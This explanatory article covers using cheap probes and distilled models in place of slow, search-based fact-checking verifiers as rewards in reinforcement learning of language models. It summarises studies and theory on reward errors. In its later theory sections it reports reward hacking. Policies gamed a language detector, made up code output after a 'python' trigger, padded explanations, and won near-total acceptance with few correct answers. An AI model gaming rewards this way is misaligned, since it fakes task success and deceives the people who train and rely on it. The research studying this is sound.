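# Training cheap probes to stand in for slow, tool-using verifiers as reinforcement learning rewards

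## Verifiers, probes and rewards: the background

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For a sum or a short program, a few lines of code can compute the reward. For a biography or a medical explanation, the procedure may have to search the web dozens of times and call a large language model after each search. A procedure that uses tools or many calls to a large model to judge one output is a slow verifier. To avoid running it on every answer, researchers collect many of its verdicts and train a faster model, called a learned scorer, to predict them. The learned scorer then supplies the reward.

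### How a reward trains a model

The model under training is the policy. Suppose its prompt is "Write a short biography of the physicist Lise Meitner". A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and draws each token from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Say the policy writes four biographies, and the reward is the share of factual claims that hold up: 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The group's average is 0.6. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, take each answer's distance from that average as the training signal, known as the advantage:

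advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of its group

The four advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The update adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of the first biography slightly more probable and those of the last two slightly less probable. The second biography has no effect. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, often its starting point. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, usually for hundreds of steps.

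This method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The formula in *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In both versions, a group whose answers all receive the same reward has advantages of zero and gives the policy no learning signal. A useful reward therefore has to distinguish better from worse answers to the same prompt. Each biography gets only one reward, so a true sentence in a bad biography becomes less probable along with the false ones. The signal identifies the right sentences only over many answers, which is one reason training needs so many rewards.

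### Tasks with a cheap check and tasks without one

Mathematics and programming suit this loop well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward for mathematics came from a rule that checks correctness, and the reward for competition programming came from running the code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately kept learned reward models out of these tasks. They had seen such models fall to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. (Overoptimisation is the related term for training that keeps raising a learned score after the quality it stands for has stopped rising or has fallen.)

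No such rule exists for a page of prose about a physicist. Chen and colleagues considered the obvious substitutes, but a language model asked to judge the page may also hallucinate, and human fact-checking costs about $4 per response, according to an earlier estimate they cite. The remaining option is to look up the claims.

### One paragraph through an expensive verifier

Here is the second of the four biographies, the one with a reward of 0.6:

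> Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1878. She earned a doctorate from the University of Vienna in 1906 and moved to Berlin in 1907, where she worked with the chemist Otto Hahn. In 1938 she fled Germany for Sweden and took a post at Uppsala University. In 1939 she and her nephew Otto Frisch published their explanation of nuclear fission in the journal *Science*. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn, and she died in Cambridge in 1971. Element 109, meitnerium, bears her name.

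*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a three-stage verifier for text like this. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore in its evaluation, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

1. **Extraction.** A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place pin it down. Opinions, advice and fiction drop out. The model also sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can replace "she" with "Lise Meitner". The paragraph above yields ten claims.
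2. **Search.** Each claim goes to Google as a query in its own right. VeriScore keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.
3. **Judgement.** A language model compares the claim with its results and marks it supported or unsupported. Every part of the claim has to be supported. Meitner did die in Cambridge, but in 1968, so the whole claim about her death fails.

Three more claims are false, because Meitner's post was in Stockholm, the fission paper appeared in *Nature*, and Hahn received the Nobel Prize alone. Six of the ten claims are true, so the factual precision is 0.6.

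Precision alone makes a poor reward, because a biography with a single supported claim would score 1.0. VeriScore therefore computes recall as well, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in a typical answer in the domain, capped at 1. If a typical answer contains 12 claims, the Meitner paragraph has a recall of 0.5, and the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.5 gives a score of about 0.55.

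A verifier that checks facts does not measure relevance. In an early run by Chen and colleagues, the policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one line saying he was an immigration attorney, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded precision alone, average precision across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance and general quality raised that figure to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. A learned scorer that perfectly matched the verifier would not measure relevance either.

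Many claims that VeriScore labels "unsupported" are ones that ten search results failed to settle. Song and colleagues had human annotators judge 320 claims against the search results for each. They found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and the remaining 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges the last two groups. Three annotators all judged the same 50 claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. A learned scorer therefore imitates a somewhat noisy target that is only a stand-in for truth.

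### What the verdicts cost

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a small model trained to imitate VeriScore, reports how long VeriScore takes and how much its searches cost. An average response has 14 sentences and contains 23 verifiable claims. To check it, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model. These calls, about 60 in all, take roughly 100 seconds, with 83.0 seconds for the language models and 21.4 for the searches. The search fees come to $0.01725 per response.

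This is tolerable for someone evaluating a few hundred answers. But a training step with 128 prompts and 32 answers to each produces 4,096 answers. Verifying them one after another, at 100 seconds each, would take nearly five days and about 94,000 searches, with $71 in search fees. A run of 300 such steps would take almost four years and cost about $21,000 for the searches alone. Group sizes vary a good deal in practice. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, while Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, sampled 32 attempts at correcting each suspect claim and trained on batches of 32,768 attempts.

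The 100-second figure overstates the delay for a laboratory with enough hardware, because the calls can run in parallel. Chen and colleagues used parallel calls to cut VeriScore's time from two minutes per response to under five seconds, running eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 processors, as many as they used to train the policy itself. The total amount of work stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, timed VeriScore at 234.5 seconds per response in sequence and 10.9 seconds in parallel, with about 33 searches and 335,000 input tokens in either case. In their training runs, rewards from FActScore, an older verifier of the same type, took 1,056 seconds per step.

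### Learned scorers

A learned scorer skips the searches. The cheapest kind makes use of numbers that a language model computes anyway. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and passes it on to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts some property of the text. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

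score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run claims with known verdicts through the language model and adjust w and b so that the scores match the verdicts as closely as possible.

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built somewhat larger probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Their probe for detecting false claims takes its input from layers 20 and 30 and has an attention step, which weighs the tokens of a claim against one another before the final sum. Its training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The approach assumes that a model trained on a vast amount of text carries some internal trace of whether a claim fits that text, even when the model's output doesn't show it. Reinforcement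 learning also changes the policy's own activations, and the policy might learn to fool a probe that reads them. Prasad and colleagues therefore compute the reward from frozen activations, which they get by running the policy's text through the unchanged base model.

The other kind of learned scorer is a small reward model, a language model that reads the text itself and outputs a score. Some of these models, such as VeriFastScore, also take search results as input. Li and colleagues trained one that needs no retrieval once trained, using claims that a verifier had checked against an index of Wikipedia and marked as supported or refuted.

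Both designs rely on amortisation, in which many expensive verdicts are collected once to train a scorer that replaces further calls. Collecting them can take many calls. Prasad and colleagues verified nearly five million extracted claims, twice each and in batches of ten, which comes to about a million calls. They estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Computing the rewards with probes cost them about $3,818. Li and colleagues spent 20 hours preparing their reward model and a set of fact checklists, and their rewards then took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. At that rate, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 78 steps, and later runs can reuse the preparation.

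### Measuring a scorer against its verifier

Suppose a probe is run on the Meitner paragraph and gives each claim a probability that VeriScore would mark it unsupported. The probe flags every claim that scores 0.7 or more. The scores below are invented.

| Claim about Meitner | Verifier's verdict | Probe's score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared the 1944 Nobel Prize with Hahn | Unsupported | 0.9 | Yes |
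| Took a post at Uppsala University | Unsupported | 0.8 | Yes |
| Earned a doctorate in Vienna in 1906 | Supported | 0.7 | Yes |
| Died in Cambridge in 1971 | Unsupported | 0.6 | No |
| Moved to Berlin in 1907 | Supported | 0.4 | No |
| Published on fission in *Science* in 1939 | Unsupported | 0.3 | No |
| Fled Germany for Sweden in 1938 | Supported | 0.2 | No |
| Was born in Vienna in 1878 | Supported | 0.1 | No |
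| Worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin | Supported | 0.1 | No |
| Gave her name to element 109 | Supported | 0.1 | No |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here two out of three, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the probe flags, here two out of four, or 0.5. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe would also flag the false date of death, raising both to 0.75. VeriScore's precision and recall are different quantities that describe an answer.

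AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random unsupported claim above a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim. The probe orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

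Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The four highest scores average 0.75, and three of those four claims (75%) are unsupported. The other six scores average 0.20, and one of those six claims (17%) is unsupported. The averages are close to the observed frequencies, but ten claims are far too few to establish good calibration. Halving every score would leave the order of the claims and the AUROC unchanged, but the probabilities would be much too low and no score would reach the 0.7 threshold.

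A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. The detection probe of Prasad and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. On text from their trained policy, with the threshold at 0.7, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false claims.

One can average the claim scores to get a reward for the whole answer, as Li and colleagues do with their reward model. The probe's scores in the table average 0.42, so the Meitner paragraph gets a reward of 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, close to the verifier's 0.60. The match is partly luck, because two large errors cancel. The true claim about the doctorate gets 0.7 too little credit, and the false claim about *Science* gets 0.7 too much. Training a policy on this score would do little to stop it from naming the wrong journal.

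## Theory: what a cheap scorer can recover and what its errors do to training

The invented probe in the Meitner example gave the false claim about *Science* only a 0.3 chance of being unsupported. It may have trained on too few claims, in which case more verdicts would have corrected it. Or the activations may have contained no information about where the fission paper appeared, and no amount of training would have helped. Both causes would produce the same scores, but they need different remedies and have different effects on a policy trained against those scores.

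### The best possible score

Let V be the expensive verifier's verdict on a claim, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. V depends on the text and on external evidence, such as the pages a search returned. The scorer receives only h, which stands for the activations or the text. Take all the claims that look the same in h, and let q be the share of them that the verifier supports:

q = P(V = 1 given h)

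The scorer has to give all these claims the same score, s. Its mean squared error on them is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

Training can reduce the first term on the right to zero by moving s to q, but it cannot change the second term, which doesn't contain s. The mean of q(1 − q) over all claims is therefore the lowest mean squared error that any scorer reading h can reach. In practice no two claims have exactly the same activations, so q describes claims that a scorer cannot learn to tell apart.

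Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims. The best possible scorer is right on 95% of the 800 claims about familiar subjects and 60% of the 200 about events after the language model's training data ends. It gets 760 + 120 = 880 claims right, so the highest possible accuracy is 88%. If q is 0.95 or 0.05 for every familiar claim and 0.6 or 0.4 for every later one, the unavoidable squared error is 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.086. The later claims account for more than half of that error. These limits depend on h, so accuracy on the same claims might be able to go higher with a model that has more recent training data or a scorer that also reads search results.

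### Four sources of loss

A scorer can fall short of the truth for four reasons.

| Source of loss | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the verifier's own labels | Ten search results fail to settle a true claim, and the verifier marks it unsupported | A better verifier |
| Information missing from h | The claim concerns an event after the model's training data ends | Retrieved evidence, or a model that has the knowledge |
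| Too little data or capacity | The training set contains hardly any claims about scientific journals | More verdicts, or a larger scorer |
| Shift in the policy's outputs | The policy starts making kinds of claims that the scorer never trained on | New verdicts on current outputs |

Comparing a scorer with its verifier cannot reveal the errors that the scorer has learned from the verifier's labels. The verifier's occasional errors average out over many examples. But if it regularly rejects true claims about obscure people, the scorer learns to reject them too, and the two still agree closely.

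A scorer that does well on a fixed test set can become less accurate as the model's outputs shift during training. The 88% ceiling assumes that a fifth of the claims concern later events. If half of them do, the ceiling drops to 77.5%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a steeper decline found by Zhou and colleagues. They tested a model that judges answers without a reference, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured the effect directly during training.

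Missing information lowers the scorer's accuracy but does not by itself mislead the policy. As long as s equals q, the average score of the policy's claims equals the share that the verifier would support, so raising one raises the other. The policy can gain a score it doesn't deserve only where s and q differ. However, it can't learn facts that h doesn't settle. If q is 0.5 for both "published in *Nature*" and "published in *Science*", the reward is the same for either journal. Leaving the journal out raises the reward, because the remaining, safer claims have a higher average.

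### Constant error rates slow learning

Suppose the scorer accepts a false claim with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a true one with probability b (the false-negative rate), whatever the claim says. A false claim then has an expected score of a, and a true claim has an expected score of 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

expected score = a + (1 − a − b)V

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the four Meitner biographies with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have expected scores of 0.83, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, which average 0.62. The advantages are +0.21, 0, −0.07 and −0.14, exactly 0.7 times the original ones. Subtracting the group's average removes a, and the remaining differences are shrunk by the factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, or J. As long as J is positive, the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

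Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a version of this for GRPO. They follow p, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, in the limit of many samples and very small steps:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps. The proof assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start of training and that the error rates don't depend on how an answer is written.

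Errors can do more harm in actual training runs than the theory suggests. Rad and colleagues found the predicted reversal at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. But Gupta and Joshi report that runs at J = 0.3 ended with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Longer training doesn't always close such a gap, because with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the theory predicts that the policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

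If a and b are known, replacing each score with (score − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals V on average, undoes the shrinkage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections from a model with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correction using both rates becomes noisy as J shrinks, and that nobody has tested either correction on errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

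### Errors that depend on the answer push the policy

Now let the score also depend on a feature f of the answer that has nothing to do with truth, such as its length or a confident tone:

expected score = a + (1 − a − b)V + c·f

Subtracting the group's averages, written V̄ and f̄, gives

expected advantage = (1 − a − b)(V − V̄) + c(f − f̄)

The second term rewards any answer that has more of the feature than its group's average. Suppose only the third Meitner biography has a confident tone, which adds 0.2 to its score. The scores become 0.83, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.48, and the advantages become +0.16, −0.05, +0.08 and −0.19. Training now makes the third biography more probable and the second less probable, even though the second is more accurate.

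The push towards a confident tone ends once every answer has it, because f − f̄ is then zero, but the push towards length has no natural stopping point.

Rare errors can matter because training draws so many samples. If 1% of false answers get a high score, a group of four false answers has a 4% chance of containing at least one of them. For 256 false answers, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. The update then makes the high-scoring false answer more probable. A trained scorer is a fixed function, so it gives the same text the same undeserved score every time, and whatever feature produced that score can spread through the policy's answers. If the error were random instead, the same answer would probably score low next time and the gain would fade.

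### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such errors add up. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy models of various sizes on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

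R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score since the start of training. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their initial values. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. For any α and β, the policy has lost its whole gain once d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

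Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, so the gold score can be predicted. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. At a given distance, a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

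These curves cover only part of the problem of replacing a verifier that searches the web, because the gold model was itself a reward model that needed no outside evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A laboratory therefore can't use their curves to work out how many verdicts to collect.

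### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Two papers from the spring of 2026 seem to disagree about how much reward errors harm training. In both, an imperfect checker supplies the reward, as a learned scorer would, and an exact test measures the true result.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group of answers with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. An inversion turns every advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which has the same sign as A for any p below 0.5. On 90 validation problems, the average reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 up to p = 0.20, fell two points short at p = 0.30, and dropped substantially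 from p = 0.40. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few problems and only three to six runs per setting. At p = 0.20, the 95% interval for the difference from the clean run extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of individual answers instead of whole groups, which scrambles the ranking within a group. With p = 0.10, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results, which is closer to using a learned scorer. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.704, and the true reward later declined while the scores from that model rose. There was only one run for each.

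Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave the checker consistent errors. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, and training without checker errors raised the share of correct answers from about 20% to 90%. Random errors and consistent false negatives only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without checker errors.

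The difference comes from the behaviour that accompanies each word. When the policy began an answer with "Certainly", it still did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, so a large sample doesn't guarantee that a rare error will spread.

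The checker's initial error rate did not predict any of this. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right number, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on only one side. That halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to err in that direction.

The two papers tested different errors, and Plesner and colleagues say theirs did not include persistent blind spots. Gupta and Joshi also conclude across their 58 studies that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of rewards were randomly flipped, although J was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

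A learned scorer's errors are persistent, so they are closer to those in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. But the policy can't always exploit a persistent error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Wrong answer keys can do harm without any trigger. When Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong keys, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points with 100%. A probe that reads the base model's activations may make similar errors, because a misconception that the policy shares with the base model could look like knowledge in both.

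Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a measurement they could take before training to predict the damage from a checker's errors. The policies they trained explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered. They measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher (for a yes-or-no property, 1 minus the AUROC). One checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, and its selection error was 0.208 because it could not detect unnecessary features. Training against it raised its score to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the trained policy cited eight features when three were enough.

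For a given selection error, checkers that scored too generously did more than twice as much damage as those that scored too harshly. Random noise only diluted the learning signal. The sufficiency checker did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied too much to predict. The measurement also depended on including padded explanations in the test texts, so an AUROC measured on ordinary text could miss the weakness.

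### What the scores cannot reveal

The "python" experiment is a problem for the theory of constant error rates. The checker accepted every correct answer, so b was zero and J could not fall below zero. By Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy should never have declined. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this situation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assuming a fixed checker with no false negatives and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps.

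The probability of a correct answer is then the probability of acceptance times the share of accepted answers that are correct. If acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share of errors among accepted answers rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward rises but correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Moya and colleagues prove that the reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment, the growing share of errors lowers correctness more than rising acceptance raises it.

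They trace the growth of that share to two mechanisms. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, for example if all accepted answers are fluent and the errors are the most fluent. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit the errors. In a small simulation, correctness improved when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start and fell throughout when they made up 50%. At 30% it rose and then fell, so an early improvement does not prove that a scorer is safe.

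The training record also can't show whether the checker accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues compare two hypothetical cases with the same prompts, policy and checker. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so every score, gradient and probability in the record has the same distribution. No alarm that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. Even if we know that errors exist, no method can guarantee to identify them, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers.

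These are worst-case results, and they exclude anything else that a person reading the answers might know. They also assume no false negatives, which doesn't fit a typical probe, since 15% of the claims that the probe of Prasad and colleagues flagged as false were true. But Moya and colleagues found a large gap between acceptance and correctness in an experiment where a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence and the checker looked only at the last two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. The researchers had made the error easy to find by putting a misleading hint in every prompt and examples of the error in the initial training data. They reversed the decline in accuracy by auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness, which could not be determined from the checker's scores alone.

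## Agreement studies: small models distilled from fact-checking systems

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger system. Rajendhran and colleagues distilled VeriScore into VeriFastScore by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to do in one call what VeriScore does in about 60. VeriFastScore reads an answer together with search results and lists the answer's verifiable claims, labelling each as supported or unsupported.

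### One call, with evidence

VeriScore extracts the claims and then searches for each one. VeriFastScore has no list of claims when it searches, so it sends each sentence of the answer to Google and keeps the top ten results. The snippets for an average answer come to about 4,000 tokens. Sentences can make poor queries. For example, a search for "She earned a doctorate from the University of Vienna in 1906" may return pages about somebody else because the sentence doesn't name Meitner.

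Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's output for 8,942 answers, which included roughly 160,000 labelled claims. VeriScore based those labels on its own searches, while VeriFastScore reads the results of the sentence searches. Only 17% of the web pages VeriScore found also appeared in those results, and for about 40% of claims the two sets of results had no page in common. A label could therefore be correct given VeriScore's evidence but have no basis in the evidence VeriFastScore reads.

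For this reason, the training had two stages. The first used VeriScore's own evidence, so that the model would learn to base its labels on the evidence given. In the second, 60% of the evidence came from claim searches and 40% from sentence searches. The table shows how closely the results match VeriScore's. GPT-4o-mini checked whether differently worded claims meant the same thing.

| Model | Evidence searched by | Same label | Different label | Claim missing | Correlation of answer scores |
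|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore | Claim | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.3% | 0.87 |
| VeriFastScore, first stage only | Sentence | 50.8% | 20.8% | 27.7% | 0.75 |
| VeriFastScore | Sentence | 66.0% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | Sentence | 19.3% | 8.2% | 71.2% | 0.33 |

The third row is the realistic case because VeriFastScore searches for evidence by sentence when it is used. Worse evidence probably explains much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.80, but the first row also includes answers from a second dataset, which could explain part of it. GPT-4o did badly mainly because it left out claims, and it listed none for 29% of the answers.

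Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, or 9.9 times as fast excluding search time. Their average times imply smaller speedups. VeriScore takes 104.4 seconds per answer and VeriFastScore takes 23.0, a ratio of 4.5. Excluding search time, the averages are 83.0 and 9.5 seconds, a ratio of 8.7. The published figures may be averages of the speedup on each answer, but the time saved over a training run depends on the average times. At 23 seconds each, checking 4,096 answers one after another would take 26 hours instead of nearly five days, and the searches would cost $43 instead of $71. Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore poorly suited to reinforcement learning because it still has to read long evidence and write out every claim.

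### Why claim errors matter more than the correlation suggests

VeriFastScore and VeriScore give the same label to 79% of the claims they both find (66.0 out of 83.6). Labelling every claim as supported would match about 59% of VeriScore's labels on this dataset. The answer scores correlate at 0.80 even though VeriFastScore mislabels about one shared claim in five, judged by VeriScore.

The two figures are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did in the table of Meitner claims. If 21% of labels are wrong, an answer with 20 claims will have about four wrong labels. But if the errors are independent and equally common in each direction, the number of supported claims will typically be off by only two, which changes the answer's precision by 0.10. That error is tolerable when comparing two language models over hundreds of answers. When Rajendhran and colleagues ranked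 12 language models by their average scores on 100 prompts, the correlation with VeriScore was 0.94.

Such errors matter more in reinforcement learning. An error of 0.10 can reverse the order of two Meitner biographies with true scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If the reward applies to each claim separately, errors within an answer don't cancel out. The policy gets credit for a false claim that the scorer accepts and a penalty for a true one that it rejects.

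One of the researchers checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand, drawn from only 21 answers, and found 8.5% of the labels wrong given the evidence supplied. Of those errors, 76% labeled unsupported claims as supported, often because the evidence mentioned similar people or events from another time or place. The error rate is well below the 21% disagreement with VeriScore, so some of that disagreement probably comes from differences in the evidence or from VeriScore's own mistakes.

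### Retesting the small model and its teacher

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, reran VeriFastScore and VeriScore on 22,532 claims from answers in VeriFastScore's test data. Their main measure was macro-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label, averaged over the two labels. VeriFastScore reached 70.6. VeriScore, with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model, reached only 63.4, although an earlier run of VeriScore had produced the reference labels. Different models and different search results may account for the changed verdicts. Perfect agreement with one set of VeriScore labels is therefore not a sensible target for a learned scorer.

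Zheng and colleagues also used FaStFact-Bench, a dataset of 6,954 human-labelled claims. VeriFastScore scored 65.0 on it and VeriScore 60.9, so the small model did at least as well as its teacher. It still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, compared with 50% for VeriScore. This share is the false-positive rate, a, in the formula for constant error rates. These figures cover only the claims that each system extracted in roughly the same words as the reference list, and both systems often divided the text differently from the human annotators.

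The tests served as a comparison for EAVer, a new verifier that groups claims about the same subject. It labels a group without searching if its confidence is high for every claim, and otherwise runs a search for the group. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 had written with access to the correct labels. The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore, and its macro-F1 was 73.4 on the first dataset and 74.1 on the second. Before this training, and without search, Qwen3-8B had accepted about 89% of the unsupported claims in both datasets.

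EAVer's accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence. It was right on 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches, while claims with rare names lead to precise ones.

### The variant that output a single score

Writing out every claim takes most of VeriFastScore's computing time, so Rajendhran and colleagues also tried to predict the answer's overall score directly. They added a small scoring layer to the language model. One version used the last token's activations, and another combined all tokens' activations with an attention layer. In some trials they froze the language model and trained only the added layers, which made the scorer a probe.

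The best variant was 75% accurate on its training data, 55% on validation data and 45% on test data. The paper doesn't define what counts as an accurate score, so these figures can't be compared with the claim accuracies above. Rajendhran and colleagues called the generalisation "abysmal" and abandoned the idea.

One likely cause of the failure is the small number of training labels. Only 4,860 training answers had evidence from sentence searches, and each supplied a single score. The claim lists for the same answers contain about 97,000 labels and show which parts of the text each label refers to. The fall from 75% to 45% fits this explanation, since a large model can memorise features of a few thousand answers that don't carry over to new ones. Missing evidence does not explain the failure, because the variant read the same kind of search results as the successful model.

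The form of the output may matter too. A model that writes a list can handle claims one at a time and refer back to what it has already written. The single-score variant has to find about 20 claims, compare each with the evidence and combine the results before it produces any output. Its accuracy was only 75% on the training data, which suggests that this was difficult even for answers it had already seen. Rajendhran and colleagues tried training the model on both tasks at once, which should have helped with either problem, but no experiment separates the two. The result suggests caution about predicting one score for a long answer, since a probe that scores one claim at a time has an easier task and many more labels.

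### Moving the searches to a preparation stage

Li and colleagues at Baidu designed a reward that needs no search during training. For each of about 13,000 questions, they sampled eight answers from the base model and extracted the claims. Qwen2.5-72B then compared each claim with ten Wikipedia documents and marked it as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence.

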